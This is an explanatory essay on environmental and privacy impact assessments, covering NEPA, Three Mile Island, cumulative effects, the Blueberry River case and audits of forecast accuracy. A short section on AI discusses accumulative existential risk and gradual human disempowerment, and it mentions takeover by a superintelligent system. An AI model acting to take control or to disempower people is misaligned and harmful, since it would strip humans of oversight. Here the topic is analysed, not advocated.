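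Finally, the appeals court had treated the severity of the residents' distress as a reason to bring it within NEPA. Rehnquist replied that "the gravity of harm does not change its character". In his hospital example, even many deaths would not count as environmental effects. This follows logically from a law about the environment, but it also means that an agency considers a harm's severity only after the harm has passed the causal test, so severity cannot bring a harm within an assessment's scope. The ruling is therefore good evidence that seriousness does not decide what an assessment covers, but weaker evidence that ease of measurement does, because the main test was about cause.

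Rehnquist left it to Congress to give agencies a clearer instruction if it wanted them to consider psychological harm. Before the appeals court published its opinions, Senator James McClure had proposed an amendment to restrict the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from considering stress in licensing cases. He withdrew it when two other senators promised hearings, according to a memo to the NRC's commissioners.

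Psychological harm can still count under NEPA after the decision. *Psychological harm after PANE*, an article from the law firm of PANE's lawyer, argues that agencies must still generally consider it. Brennan's opinion suggests that whether it counts depends on its cause, since he contrasted the fear of an accident with distress from the "direct sensory impact" of a physical change. In the invented bypass example, sleeplessness caused by traffic noise could count, while a parent's constant dread of a lorry crashing outside the school probably could not.

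### After the restart

The restart of Unit 1 in 1985 let psychologists test what the residents had predicted. University of Pittsburgh researchers had recorded psychiatric symptoms in a group of local mothers of young children before the restart. Symptoms rose afterwards, according to *Mental health effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor restart*, and a sizable group of the mothers reported relatively serious distress.

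The researchers had earlier readings, so they did not have to rely on the mothers' memories of how they used to feel. But timing alone can't prove that the restart caused the rise. Mothers of young children may also have been more worried than their neighbours, since the governor's evacuation advice had been aimed at families like theirs, so the result doesn't show how common serious distress was in the whole population.

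The study also bears on Rehnquist's worry about political disagreement. The best predictors of the mothers' symptoms after the restart were major depression or generalised anxiety following the accident, together with symptoms and beliefs about personal risk just before the restart. A history of illness is hard to explain as opposition to a policy. But beliefs about risk also predicted symptoms, and Rehnquist thought the perception of risk was the link that made the causal chain too long.

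*Psychological adaptation of residents following restart of Three Mile Island in 1985* (Prince-Embury and Rooney, 1995) found that psychological symptoms eased between 1985 and 1989 among residents who stayed in the area. Over the same period, these residents felt less in control, trusted experts less and became more afraid of cancer. If their symptoms had simply been an expression of disapproval, they should have risen as trust fell. Prince-Embury and Rooney suggest that the residents adapted. Another possible explanation is that the most distressed residents had moved away, which would make the remaining group look healthier.

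PANE's prediction was therefore at least partly right. Residents warned of a harm in advance, the regulator declined to study it, and researchers then found a rise in symptoms in a group likely to be vulnerable. The evidence does not establish the severe damage to whole communities that PANE also predicted, and the later fall in symptoms suggests that for many people the effect did not last.

### Forecasting distress

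Any method for including distress in an assessment must address Wilkey's objection that an agency has to predict distress as well as measure it. Measuring existing distress was already feasible at the time. PANE told the appeals court that doctors could diagnose post-traumatic neurosis with standardised tests, and the NRC's staff listed several studies of the accident's psychological effects, including work by the Pennsylvania Department of Health and a medical centre in Hershey. Such results could have served as a baseline.

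For *Restarting TMI unit one*, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed earlier research, held focus groups, profiled the local communities and surveyed residents. They concluded that the restart would cause social conflict, and that 30% to 50% of the population had characteristics associated with vulnerability to harm. They did not try to predict how large the effects would be.

The missing figure was the percentage of vulnerable people who would become ill after a restart. Suppose 10,000 people live near a reactor and 40% of them, or 4,000, are vulnerable. If 2% of the vulnerable group become ill, that is 80 people, but if 20% do, it is 800. A survey before the restart can show how many people are vulnerable, but the percentage who become ill has to come from studies of earlier events.

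At the 1982 workshop, the NRC asked its experts how far existing studies could help to infer the likely range of stress. A follow-up study such as the Pittsburgh one could supply a rate for the next restart after an accident. But an assessor would have to be cautious about applying that rate elsewhere, since the country had had only one accident of this kind.

The licensing board's approach needed less information. To choose between ways of reducing fear, the agency needs to know whether residents who can see a radiation monitor worry less than those who can't, not how many people will become ill in total. Wilkey thought that even the monitors' effect would be guesswork, but an agency could try them in a few neighbourhoods and survey people before and after.

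*Psychological distress as a factor in environmental impact assessment* describes methods that researchers later used to measure distress around hazardous technologies. It also reports that experts associated with the case thought the claim that distress couldn't be quantified was not entirely valid, and that they regretted losing a chance to develop ways of including psychological effects in impact statements. NEPA still required agencies to develop methods for "presently unquantified" values. But after the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need not study distress caused by risk, agencies had little legal reason to develop methods for forecasting it.

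## What happens to harms that accumulate from many small decisions?

A developer who splits a road in two to stay below a significance threshold has planned the whole road, but many harms build up without a plan, through separate decisions by people who may never have heard of each other. The combined effect of many past, present and future actions, each of which may be small alone, is called a cumulative effect. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, attribute most modern environmental problems to actions that add up and interact in this way.

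The White House council's 1978 rules required US agencies to consider cumulative effects. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) quotes the definition, which refers to "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over time". The council dropped the requirement in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew all its rules in 2025.

### Two hundred small projects

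Suppose a county's planners treat the loss of more than 1% of its woodland as significant. Over thirty years, 200 developers each apply to clear 0.5% of whatever woodland remains. Every application falls below the threshold, so the planners approve them all. Together, the projects remove about 63% of the woodland, because the share left is 0.995 to the power 200, or about 0.37.

The planners missed this because they applied the threshold to each project and never to all of them together. The baseline also hid the loss, because a consultant measures the woodland as it stands when a client applies. The assessment for the last project therefore starts from 369 hectares, predicts the loss of less than two, and need not mention the 631 hectares already gone. Blakley and Russell (2019), in *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, cite a similar problem with wind farms, where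 each assessor chooses a baseline independently. The paper they cite calls this "shifting baseline syndrome".

A consultant who wanted to add up the losses might not have the data, because developers often keep their plans confidential. *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) reports that some assessors could not get other companies' plans, as happened with the Cheviot coal mine in Alberta. Nobody in the invented county is responsible for the total, because each developer answers for one site and each planning officer decides one application.

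The county could instead require that at least 700 hectares of the wood remain. The 72nd project would then be the first to break the rule. Its developer could fairly complain, because the project would clear only 3.5 hectares, while the first developer cleared five. Duinker and Greig accept that a company may legitimately ask why it should deal with other people's future projects. But this complaint is about who should bear the burden of protecting the wood, and the county can answer it by sharing out the 300 hectares that may be cleared in advance of any project.

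Small effects can also add up to sudden harm once they pass a threshold. In an example from Duinker and Greig, fish in a stream are unharmed until people remove more than 70% of the water. One project takes 40% and has no detectable effect. Another takes 35%, which would also have been harmless alone. Together they take 75%, which devastates the fish. An assessor would approve both projects if they assumed that a project with no significant effect of its own cannot contribute to a significant cumulative effect.

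### How often assessors consider the total

McCold and Holman (1995), in *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, read 89 environmental assessments, the middle level of review in the US. Only 35 (39%) mentioned cumulative impacts. Eight of those said there were none but gave no evidence, and five called the potential impacts insignificant without analysis. So in 67 of the 89, the agency either ignored the question or answered it without support. Eighteen assessments listed other actions that could add to the harm, but only similar ones, usually the agency's own responsibility.

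McCold and Holman's sample came from the first half of 1992. In *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments*, Burris, Knox and colleagues (1997) found much the same in a smaller sample of 30 assessments. Only 14 used the term "cumulative impacts", and those seldom made clear how large an area or how long a period they covered.

Full impact statements were somewhat better. Cooper and Canter (1997) reviewed 33 of them in *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements* and found that practice had improved since 1990 but was still inconsistent. They attribute the historical neglect of cumulative impacts to limited methods and procedures, not to a lack of importance. That supports the thesis that assessors favour what they can measure, although a review of documents can't show why their writers left something out.

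An assessment can reasonably not mention cumulative effects when a project has nothing else around it. But these samples probably understate the problem, because they leave out the categorical exclusions that make up most federal decisions. Blakley and Russell call it a paradox that many small projects can add up to a large effect but are often too small to trigger an assessment. They cite research in which hydropower schemes under 50 megawatts affected more river length per megawatt than large dams did.

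By 2020 US assessors usually mentioned cumulative effects. Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States*, examined decisions by the Bureau of Land Management in Alaska and Colorado. The agency frequently considered cumulative effects but rarely included the methods, citations and scope that its own policy recommended. It consistently analyzed air quality in more detail than anything else. This may be because assessors have established models for air pollution, but detailed legal standards for air could also explain it.

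Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Duinker and Greig rely on two decades of experience in Canada and say they did not review a sample of cases, though they cite a review of 12 Canadian assessments that found inadequate scoping and weak follow-up. They conclude that the practice was "doing more damage than good", because the public would assume that somebody was managing the total impact. The Wildlife Society reports on a study of assessments from seven places, including Brazil, Wales and New Zealand, which found that many failed to consider cumulative impacts. Gerald Singh, the study's lead author, says this is partly because developers often write the assessments or hire the firms that do.

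Blakley and Russell reviewed 171 papers published between 2008 and 2018, all in English and 60% from North America. The most common complaint was that researchers and officials still had not agreed on a definition of a cumulative effect. The measures for social effects were the weakest. One study they cite found that assessors tended to use narrow economic indicators such as revenue and jobs. It suggested adding self-assessed quality of life and how fairly a community shares the benefits.

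### The Blueberry River case

In 2021 a Canadian judge considered the combined effects of projects that officials had approved one at a time. The Blueberry River First Nations, in north-eastern British Columbia, joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protects their right to hunt, trap and fish, but lets the government "take up" land for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging. The First Nations' traditional territory covers 38,000 square kilometres, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, and includes a major gas basin. They argued that wells, logging, roads, farms and hydroelectric works had together left them too little land to exercise their treaty rights. They didn't challenge any particular permit.

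Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia agreed in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021). By 2018, 85% of the claim area lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, up from 73% in 2016. Less than 14% of the claim area was intact forest. Moose, caribou and smaller fur-bearing animals had all declined, and Burke found that development was a likely or significant cause.

The province replied that members still hunted there. Chief Marvin Yahey had described 80% of one family's trapping area as no longer peaceful, and the province argued that the other 20% must therefore still be peaceful. Burke wrote that deciding whether the province had infringed the treaty was "not a mathematical exercise". She considered the quality of people's experience on the land, which had no unit of measurement, alongside the maps and wildlife counts. One elder, Jerry Davis, testified that the land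 had been "destroyed" and that young people were losing interest in hunting because they watched relatives search for animals and find none.

According to Terry, Fortier and colleagues (2021) in *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty*, this was the first time a Canadian court had found that many policies and projects together, rather than one specific action, had infringed treaty rights. Burke declared that the province could no longer authorise activities that unjustifiably infringed those rights, but suspended the declaration for six months so that the two sides could negotiate. She also told them to set up enforceable ways to assess and manage the cumulative impact. Existing permits remained valid.

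The province did not appeal, and it signed an agreement with Blueberry later that year, according to the law firm JFK Law. A March 2023 legal commentary listed on vLex's *Yahey v. British Columbia* page describes further agreements with Blueberry and other First Nations that reopened land to development while minimising new disturbance. The ruling therefore changed how the province approves projects, but it is too early to know whether the moose and caribou will recover.

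The case meets the test for strong evidence of neglect, because people raised a harm beforehand and a court later confirmed it was serious. Burke found that the province had known of Blueberry's concerns for at least a decade. But difficulty of measurement explains little of the failure, since a technician with a map could calculate how much land lay within 250 metres of a road or well. The larger problem was split responsibility. Olszynski (2023) notes that two agencies oversaw oil and gas. One sold companies the rights to the resource, and the other issued permits. Staff at the first agency did not think these sales affected treaty rights. The province had a policy on cumulative effects, but Burke found that it set no thresholds and created no new legal requirements. The campaign group West Coast Environmental Law (2021) also blames fragmentation, a lack of accountability and delay.

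Blueberry could also enforce a constitutional right. In most places where small projects add up, nobody has a treaty to sue under.

### Assessing a whole region

The usual proposal is to assess the region before any individual project. In a regional assessment, a government chooses what it wants to protect, such as a caribou herd, then studies everything that affects it across a river basin or other natural area. In a strategic assessment, officials examine a plan or policy, such as a twenty-year programme of gas drilling, before companies propose individual wells. In the invented county, either kind of assessment could set the 700-hectare floor and decide where building may go. Assessors would then only need to check whether each later project fitted the plan.

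Duinker and Greig want governments to lead this work because no single company has the data or the authority. Governments would then recover the cost from developers who later use the results. Duinker and Greig also want assessors to test several possible futures. Assessors often look only a few years ahead and try to predict the most likely course of development, so they can miss a project that arrives just after their forecast ends.

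Some evidence suggests that broader assessments are better documents. Rutherford and colleagues found that the Bureau's wider analyses included methods and scope more often than the site-level ones that relied on them. Blakley and Russell report signs of more innovative work at the regional level, partly because regional work usually happens outside the formal approval process. But that can also mean nobody has to follow the results. Duinker and Greig cite the Oak Ridges Moraine in Ontario, where planners developed a regional framework that was never used to manage cumulative effects.

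A legal duty doesn't guarantee good analysis either. The European Union has required strategic assessment of plans since a 2001 directive, but a 2010 study of Germany that Blakley and Russell cite found that assessors still lacked the knowledge and methods to deal with cumulative effects. None of these studies compares habitats in regions with and without a regional assessment. The case for regional assessment rests mainly on logic, which is strong, and on the quality of documents. Whether it protects more woodland probably depends on whether the limits bind the officials who issue permits.

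### The same problem with AI

Assessments under AI rules mostly cover one system, one use or one company at a time. Suppose a teenager does homework with one company's chatbot, talks to another company's companion app in the evening and asks a third for advice about friends. Each product replaces a little writing practice or a few conversations with other people. Each company could study its own users and honestly report an effect too small to matter. No assessor would examine the teenager's whole week, and no company could see the others' chat logs.

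The baseline can also shift. A developer may compare a new model with the previous one among people who already rely on AI. If each version makes users slightly more dependent, every comparison will show only a small change, even when users of the tenth version are much more dependent than people who never used the product.

Some researchers apply this reasoning to society as a whole. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and loss of trust interact over time and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

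Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any sudden takeover. Employers and governments have had to respond to ordinary people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. Each decision to replace some of that work with AI may be sensible, but together these decisions reduce the need to respond. These losses of control can also reinforce each other, for example if companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the state.

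These are arguments about how harm could accumulate, and neither work has an equivalent of Burke's map. A critic could reply that benefits accumulate too, and that voters, courts and customers react as harms grow. Kulveit and colleagues answer that such corrections depend on the human influence that is being lost. A product assessment cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns the combined effect of thousands of products. Frontier safety frameworks may not cover accumulated harm either. Under its framework, OpenAI, for example, tracks a harm only if it is immediate or irremediable.

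### Many institutions, one model

Accumulated harm is easier to demonstrate when many institutions use the same model. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2^5, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use one model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is 2,000 in 10,000. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so five separate assessments would not show how many qualified applicants were rejected by all five.

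The real difference would be smaller, because human recruiters share prejudices and make overlapping mistakes too. The effect doesn't require a bad model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that employers can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each employer alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often, while sharing a base model had less consistent effects.

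For this harm, unlike the loss of the woodland, it is obvious whom to ask. The company that supplies the model can correct it for every employer at once. An assessor could also measure the harm with ordinary statistics by comparing all five employers' decisions on the same applicants, but would need access to those decisions, which the employers hold separately.

### Where the comparison breaks down

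A regional assessor can limit a study to one river basin, but most AI products have no fixed territory. Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, recommend a "place-based" approach to auditing algorithms, drawing on the environmental justice movement. This suits a data centre that takes water from a particular river. For a chatbot that people use in a hundred countries, a group of people would be a better unit of assessment than a place. A government could follow the pupils in a school district, or everyone who applies for a certain kind of job, and record every AI system that affects them.

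Exposure to AI can also change much faster than a landscape. Builders need years to add 200 projects to a wood, but in a single day a company can add a chatbot to an app that millions of people already use. By the time researchers record a baseline, few people may be left who have not used the product. The assessor would then need older surveys, or a comparison with people who received the feature later.

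Frequent updates to AI systems make it harder to identify the cause of a harm. A road stays largely the same for five years, but someone who uses a chatbot for that long may talk to a dozen different models under one name. If researchers find that this user has become dependent on the chatbot, they may be unable to tell which version was responsible or whether the current one would have the same effect.

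An AI developer can also update a product to remove a harmful behaviour for every user overnight, whereas a forest cleared for a road takes decades to regrow. But the update changes only the product, so users who have lost a skill or withdrawn from their friends may still need time and help to recover.

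## Do environmental assessments change decisions?

Leaving a harm out of an assessment matters most when the assessment affects the decision. NEPA requires US agencies to study environmental effects but not to choose the least harmful option, so any influence has to be indirect. Officials may learn from the forecasts, the agency may hire specialists who care more about the environment than its existing staff do, or outsiders may read the published document and put pressure on the agency. The forecasts must be reasonably accurate for officials to learn from them, but new staff and public pressure could change a decision even if many of the figures were wrong.

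### How accurate are the predictions?

In the 1980s a team of American researchers audited 29 federal impact statements for projects such as dams, highways and housing estates. The statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Almost two-thirds used only words, less than a quarter included numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability. The team then compared 239 predicted impacts with what had happened. It rated 65 (27%) as close to the forecast and 15 as inconsistent with it. Another 64 fell within the range of a forecast too vague to test properly. Most of the rest were partly wrong or unclear.

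One of the vague forecasts, in a statement about new flats in St Paul, Minnesota, was that the schools had "sufficient capacity to handle additional students". The number of pupils at the local school could have fallen, or doubled, without contradicting this. A more definite statement, about a housing estate near a firing range in Virginia, said there was "no possibility" that bullets would overshoot the range. This proved wrong in April 1983, when military police hit several houses and gardens with a few dozen stray bullets.

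A prediction can be shown to be wrong only if it is specific and somebody checks it. If the consultants for the invented bypass had predicted "some increase in noise" at the school, they would have been right at both 53 and 75 decibels. Their forecast of 61 decibels can be tested, but only if somebody measures the noise there again after the bypass opens.

British results look better, but only for the predictions that could be checked. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 UK projects. They could check only 488 (56%) and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate, which is 44% of all the predictions. It is unknown whether the unchecked predictions were as accurate.

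In Australia, R. C. Buckley published a less favourable audit in 1991. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments* (2000), Buckley found that predictions were less than 50% accurate on average, and that a few were wrong by a factor of more than 100. This average seems to describe how close the predicted figures came to the measured ones, not how many predictions were right, so the magazine's comparison to tossing a coin is probably a misreading. Buckley's test may also have been harder to pass, because numerical predictions can be wrong in more ways than general statements can.

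The audits offer some evidence that assessments don't often miss serious harms. The American team interviewed 120 people who knew the projects and learned of only three impacts that the statements had not anticipated. The only harmful one was the release of toxic sediment by dredging in Tacoma's harbour. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for assessors in Australia and New Zealand, likewise describes wholly missed impacts as rare but over- and under-prediction as common. However, people who know a project well are most likely to remember sudden or visible damage. They may not notice a slow harm, or one spread thinly across many households.

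Agencies did forecast social effects, which made up 40% of the forecasts in the American sample, more than any other category, but these were harder to test. Of the social impacts that the team checked, about a third matched the forecast only because it was vague, compared with less than a quarter of the physical ones. The team found numerical data for only nine biological effects, although NEPA exists partly to protect wildlife and habitats.

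These gaps limit what assessors can learn. An acoustic engineer who finds that a noise forecast was off by four decibels can correct the model before the next road, but a consultant who writes that a road "may affect community cohesion" gets no such feedback. Forecasts of measurable harms may therefore improve while the others do not. In practice, few clients pay for follow-up, so even the engineer may never learn of the error. Ann Joyner, a Canadian consultant, told the magazine that firms use formulas to predict how far noise and dust will travel from a waste site, but "seldom go back afterwards" to ask the residents.

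The American team deliberately described the forecasts as "not inaccurate". It also defended some of the vagueness. The statement about the schools in St Paul was sensible to anyone deciding whether to approve the flats, although it was useless to an auditor. On this view, NEPA's main benefit was exposing agencies' plans to scrutiny, which doesn't depend on how many numbers a document contains.

### Do projects change?

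The best recent evidence that environmental assessments change decisions comes from *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025), which examined 108 US impact statements spanning 22 years for changes agencies made after public comment. In 69 cases, an agency credited the comments for changes to the alternatives it was considering, and in 45 for changes to its mitigation plans. Agencies switched to a new preferred alternative much less often, in 21 of 104 cases.

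That pattern suggests review usually adjusts a project rather than replacing it. In the bypass example, the county would be more likely to lengthen the earth bank than to move the road. The figures also rely on the agencies' own explanations, and an agency has a reason to credit the public for a change its engineers already wanted. A change in the document could also matter a lot or very little for the wildlife.

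Other researchers compared initial proposals with final decisions under NEPA and found that the final versions would do substantially less damage. They concluded that outside factors could not fully explain the difference, and that impact statements that considered more alternatives led to larger reductions. This comparison is closer to what matters, but a developer who expects to bargain may start with a bigger project than it needs, which would make the review look more effective than it was. Both kinds of study also measure plans, and there is still little evidence on what happened to rivers or forests afterwards.

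The requirement to assess also influences decisions in ways that never appear in a statement. In Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025), Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, describes two ways an agency may avoid a full statement. It may add mitigation from the start, as the county did with its earth bank, or drop the project. These choices can protect the environment, but they can also damage it, for instance if foresters avoid thinning that would reduce the risk of fire.

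Biber's other example concerns staff. Suppose an agency that builds dams employs mostly civil engineers. If the law makes it study the effects on fish, it has to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish and will argue for them inside the agency. Legal Planet links this to Serge Taylor's book *Making Bureaucracies Think*, which found such a process at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. This fits Bhatia and Wernham's explanation of why statements neglected health. When the law doesn't cover an effect, the assessment leaves it out, and the agency also has less reason to employ anyone who understands it.

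Early observers doubted that the assessments changed much. *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, a student law review article written when the act was about five years old, reports that comments from other agencies seemed to have little effect on decisions. Nobody could force the agency in charge to accept them. The article also cites the environmental lawyer Joseph Sax, who thought the new procedures had achieved little except more paperwork. Taylor's later findings suggest that this was partly because the act was still new, and specialists take years to recruit and to gain any influence.

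### What the threat of a lawsuit does

Judge Henry Friendly, who dissented in the Manhattan jail case, helped establish that courts mostly check whether an agency studied and explained the effects of its decision, not whether the decision was a good one. In a 1972 case brought by New York City, his court made a federal commission carry out NEPA's steps even though doing so would probably not change its decision. Once the commission had complied, Friendly doubted "whether much remains for a reviewing court".

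An agency that fears a lawsuit can respond by writing more, sometimes thousands of pages, but Saren points out that courts have consistently valued clarity and sound analysis over length. The Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Effectiveness Study*, written after the National Environmental Policy Act's first 25 years, found that trying to produce "litigation-proof" documents raised costs and added time but did not necessarily improve quality.

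The extra work may still help the agency. Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions spanning thirteen years and found that opponents were less likely to challenge an environmental impact statement if the agency had spent longer preparing it. Long documents may deter lawsuits, or a slower process may give the agency time to settle disputes, which would be a real benefit.

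Before the recent reforms, full statements took 4.5 years on average, but a quarter took more than six years, and those for federal highway projects averaged over seven. According to the forum post *Why did NEPA peak in 2016?*, these times have since fallen, and the number of final statements fell from 197 in 2012 to 83 in 2022. But the official time is counted from when an agency publishes a notice that it intends to write a statement, and the whole improvement came between that notice and the first draft. The post suggests that agencies may be publishing the notice later, after they have done part of the work. If so, the recorded time is a poor measure of how long a developer waits.

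Length has changed less. Zapatka and Landau found a modest cut, but part of it may only reflect agencies moving material from the main text into appendices.

This writing may sometimes address the issues that opponents might sue over instead of the ones that matter most. That is harder to establish, but Saren gives two pieces of evidence for it. More than half of NEPA lawsuits against the Forest Service have alleged that the agency wrongly skipped an assessment or a full statement. Much of the agency's legal risk therefore comes from the type of document it chooses. Saren also lists too much attention to immaterial impacts as a common failure of NEPA reviews.

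But a lawsuit can draw attention to a serious harm, as the California case about air pollution and breathing did. The effect of litigation depends on which harms courts will consider. After the Three Mile Island ruling, an agency had a legal reason to write carefully about warm water from a reactor's cooling system and almost none to write about residents' fear of another accident. A proper test would compare how many pages agencies devote to each effect with how often people sue over that effect and how much damage it does.

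### Are the reviews worth their cost?

People who want faster permits argue that the costs of review now exceed its benefits. Lawsuits over full environmental impact statements take years and agencies win most NEPA cases, so many opponents delay a project and then lose. If the project is a solar farm or a power line that would reduce pollution, the delay harms the environment. Even the threat of a lawsuit costs money, because consultants spend months preparing a document for challenges that never come.

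Defenders of NEPA reply that such cases are unusual. *Debunking the Myths Behind the NEPA Review Process* argues that the evidence does not support claims of undue delay and excessive litigation, and that streamlining the law could have significant unintended consequences. Defenders also point out that most reviews are cheap and take a few weeks or less. Ruple and Race, who calculated the one-in-450 litigation rate, also found that it fell over the period they studied.

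The average of one challenge for every 450 decisions could greatly understate the risk for large projects. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, estimate that about 50,000 federal decisions a year fall under NEPA and that only 1% of them, or 500, involve full statements. At the average rate, there would be about 110 challenges a year. Suppose, for illustration, that half of those challenges concerned full statements. Opponents would then contest about one statement in nine, which is fifty times the average rate.

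A high win rate for agencies is also ambiguous. It may mean that many lawsuits were weak, or that agencies prepared properly because they expected to be sued. If the threat of lawsuits made agencies prepare properly, weakening it would save time at first, but later reviews might get worse.

The larger difficulty is that NEPA's benefits are harder to count than its costs. An economist can add up months of delay, legal fees and consultants' bills, but there is little record of a wetland that a developer decided not to drain or a damaging scheme that an agency never proposed. Anyone who judges NEPA only by the items with a price will tend to undervalue it, just as an assessor who measures only decibels undervalues the village shop. The benefits may still be small, but the reformers' case is weak as a verdict on the whole system. It is strongest where a review caused a long delay and changed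 nothing.

### Features that go with real influence

Timing is one of the clearest influences on whether an assessment changes a decision. The Council on Environmental Quality's study found that agencies sometimes consulted other agencies and the public only after they had effectively made the decision. People who felt ignored then opposed even worthwhile projects, and the agency missed savings because it hadn't examined a full range of alternatives. A county planning a bypass can still compare routes before it buys the land, but afterwards an assessor can do little more than recommend ways to limit the harm from the chosen route.

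The changes that Stava and colleagues counted suggest that review by outsiders also helps. But other agencies were already commenting on draft statements in the early 1970s, apparently with little effect. Comments probably have more effect when the agency must answer them and a court may read the answer, although the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling has reduced that pressure.

Promises to limit harm work better when somebody can enforce them. The American auditors checked 35 mitigation measures and found that agencies had mostly carried them out as promised. The president of Ontario's association of assessors told Canadian Consulting Engineer that monitoring tends to be adequate where a permit or regulation requires it, and that the resulting data had improved water treatment projects.

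Attaching conditions to a project's approval is not enough if the government doesn't monitor and enforce them, as Australia found. By 2020 developers had referred more than 6,000 actions to the government under the national environmental law, and the Australian National Audit Office reports that 1,846 of them needed approval. Officials had approved around 1,000 projects with conditions. The Canberra Times' *Regulator failing to monitor environmental laws* reports that auditors found glaring gaps in how the responsible department monitored and enforced those conditions. The department could not tell whether its approvals were protecting the places and species the law covers.

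A mitigation measure may fail even when the developer carries it out in full. *Importance of Improved Geology and Geochemistry to Improving the Environmental Impact Statement* (Maest and Kuipers, 2007) compared predicted and actual water quality at 25 US mines. Mining had pushed pollution above water quality standards at 76% of them, and mitigation had failed at 64%. The campaign group Earthworks funded the research, and the 25 mines were case studies, so the percentages may not hold for all mines. Maest and Kuipers could identify likely causes only because someone had kept measuring the water after the mines opened. These causes included tests that almost guaranteed unreliable results because the samples seldom represented the rock as a whole.

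When nobody monitors a project, complaints from neighbours are often the only follow-up. People mostly complain about harms that they notice and can trace to a source. A resident woken at night by lorries on a new bypass knows whom to call, but one who gradually stops seeing friends after the bypass causes the village shop to close may never connect this with the road.

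## When do privacy assessments become checklists?

The US requirement to assess privacy roughly follows NEPA's approach, but it was slow to gain the outside checks that made agencies take NEPA seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, attribute much of NEPA's influence to the courts, which could halt a project, and to the White House council that issued detailed rules. When they wrote, nobody had yet challenged a privacy assessment in court, and the law gave the public no right to comment on a draft. The quality of an assessment therefore depended mostly on the agency that wrote it.

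### What the two main laws require

Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a US federal agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys an information system that holds identifiable personal data. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget requires the agency to identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, propose ways to reduce each risk and explain its final design. The agency must also state which choices it made because of the assessment. A senior official reviews the document, and the agency posts it online if practicable.

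Article 35 of the EU's data protection regulation bases the duty to write a data protection impact assessment on the level of risk, whereas the American duty depends mainly on whether an agency is acquiring or changing a system. A US agency that buys a campsite booking system must write an assessment, though it can be brief because the risk is low. A similar system in Europe might not need one. American assessments are easier for outsiders to check, since EU law doesn't require organisations to publish theirs.

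Governments in New Zealand and Canada pioneered privacy impact assessments in the mid-1990s. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that covers both countries, as well as Britain and Australia. Early supporters wanted officials to go beyond the legal rules on handling records and consider the moral and political trade-offs in a system's design.

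### Two agencies, one technology

Bamberger and Mulligan compared two US departments that wanted to put radio-readable chips in travel documents and considered the technology under the same law.

In February 2005 the State Department proposed a passport with a radio chip containing the holder's photograph and the details on the printed data page. Its published assessment was a page and a half long and did not mention radio chips or their risks. The main danger was "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the holder's knowledge and could, for example, pick out an American in a crowd. Officials had discussed skimming internally by January 2003 but did not order tests until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. The department also rejected encryption, arguing that the chip held only what was already visible in the passport, although a stranger could read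 the chip without opening the passport.

After public criticism, the department added encryption, a locking code and shielding to the cover, and the launch slipped by a year. It never examined whether a radio chip was the right choice.

The Department of Homeland Security planned to put radio tags in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they crossed a land border. Each tag would hold only a number linked to a record in the department's database. OMB's guidance let agencies skip privacy assessments for data about foreigners, but the department wrote two for the wider visitor programme, US-VISIT, of eight and 33 pages. They described how data would move through the system, who could see it, what might go wrong and how the department would respond. The department's privacy office also met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the design.

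Bamberger and Mulligan give three reasons for the difference. First, Homeland Security had a chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, whose post Congress had created. She reported directly to the department's head, and she stopped both the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments. At the State Department, responsibility for privacy fell to an assistant secretary who had many other duties, and that post was vacant for more than a year from 2005. Second, Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and other privacy specialists, and individual programmes, including US-VISIT, had their own privacy officers. Third, she helped set up a committee of outside experts who could question officials about their projects.

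Biber described this process at dam-building agencies, where a duty to study fish brings in people who care about fish. The process can also reverse. After Kelly resigned, her post was empty for ten months, and her successor had less experience of privacy policy and weaker ties to the profession. A new head of department also moved some of the privacy office's authority elsewhere.

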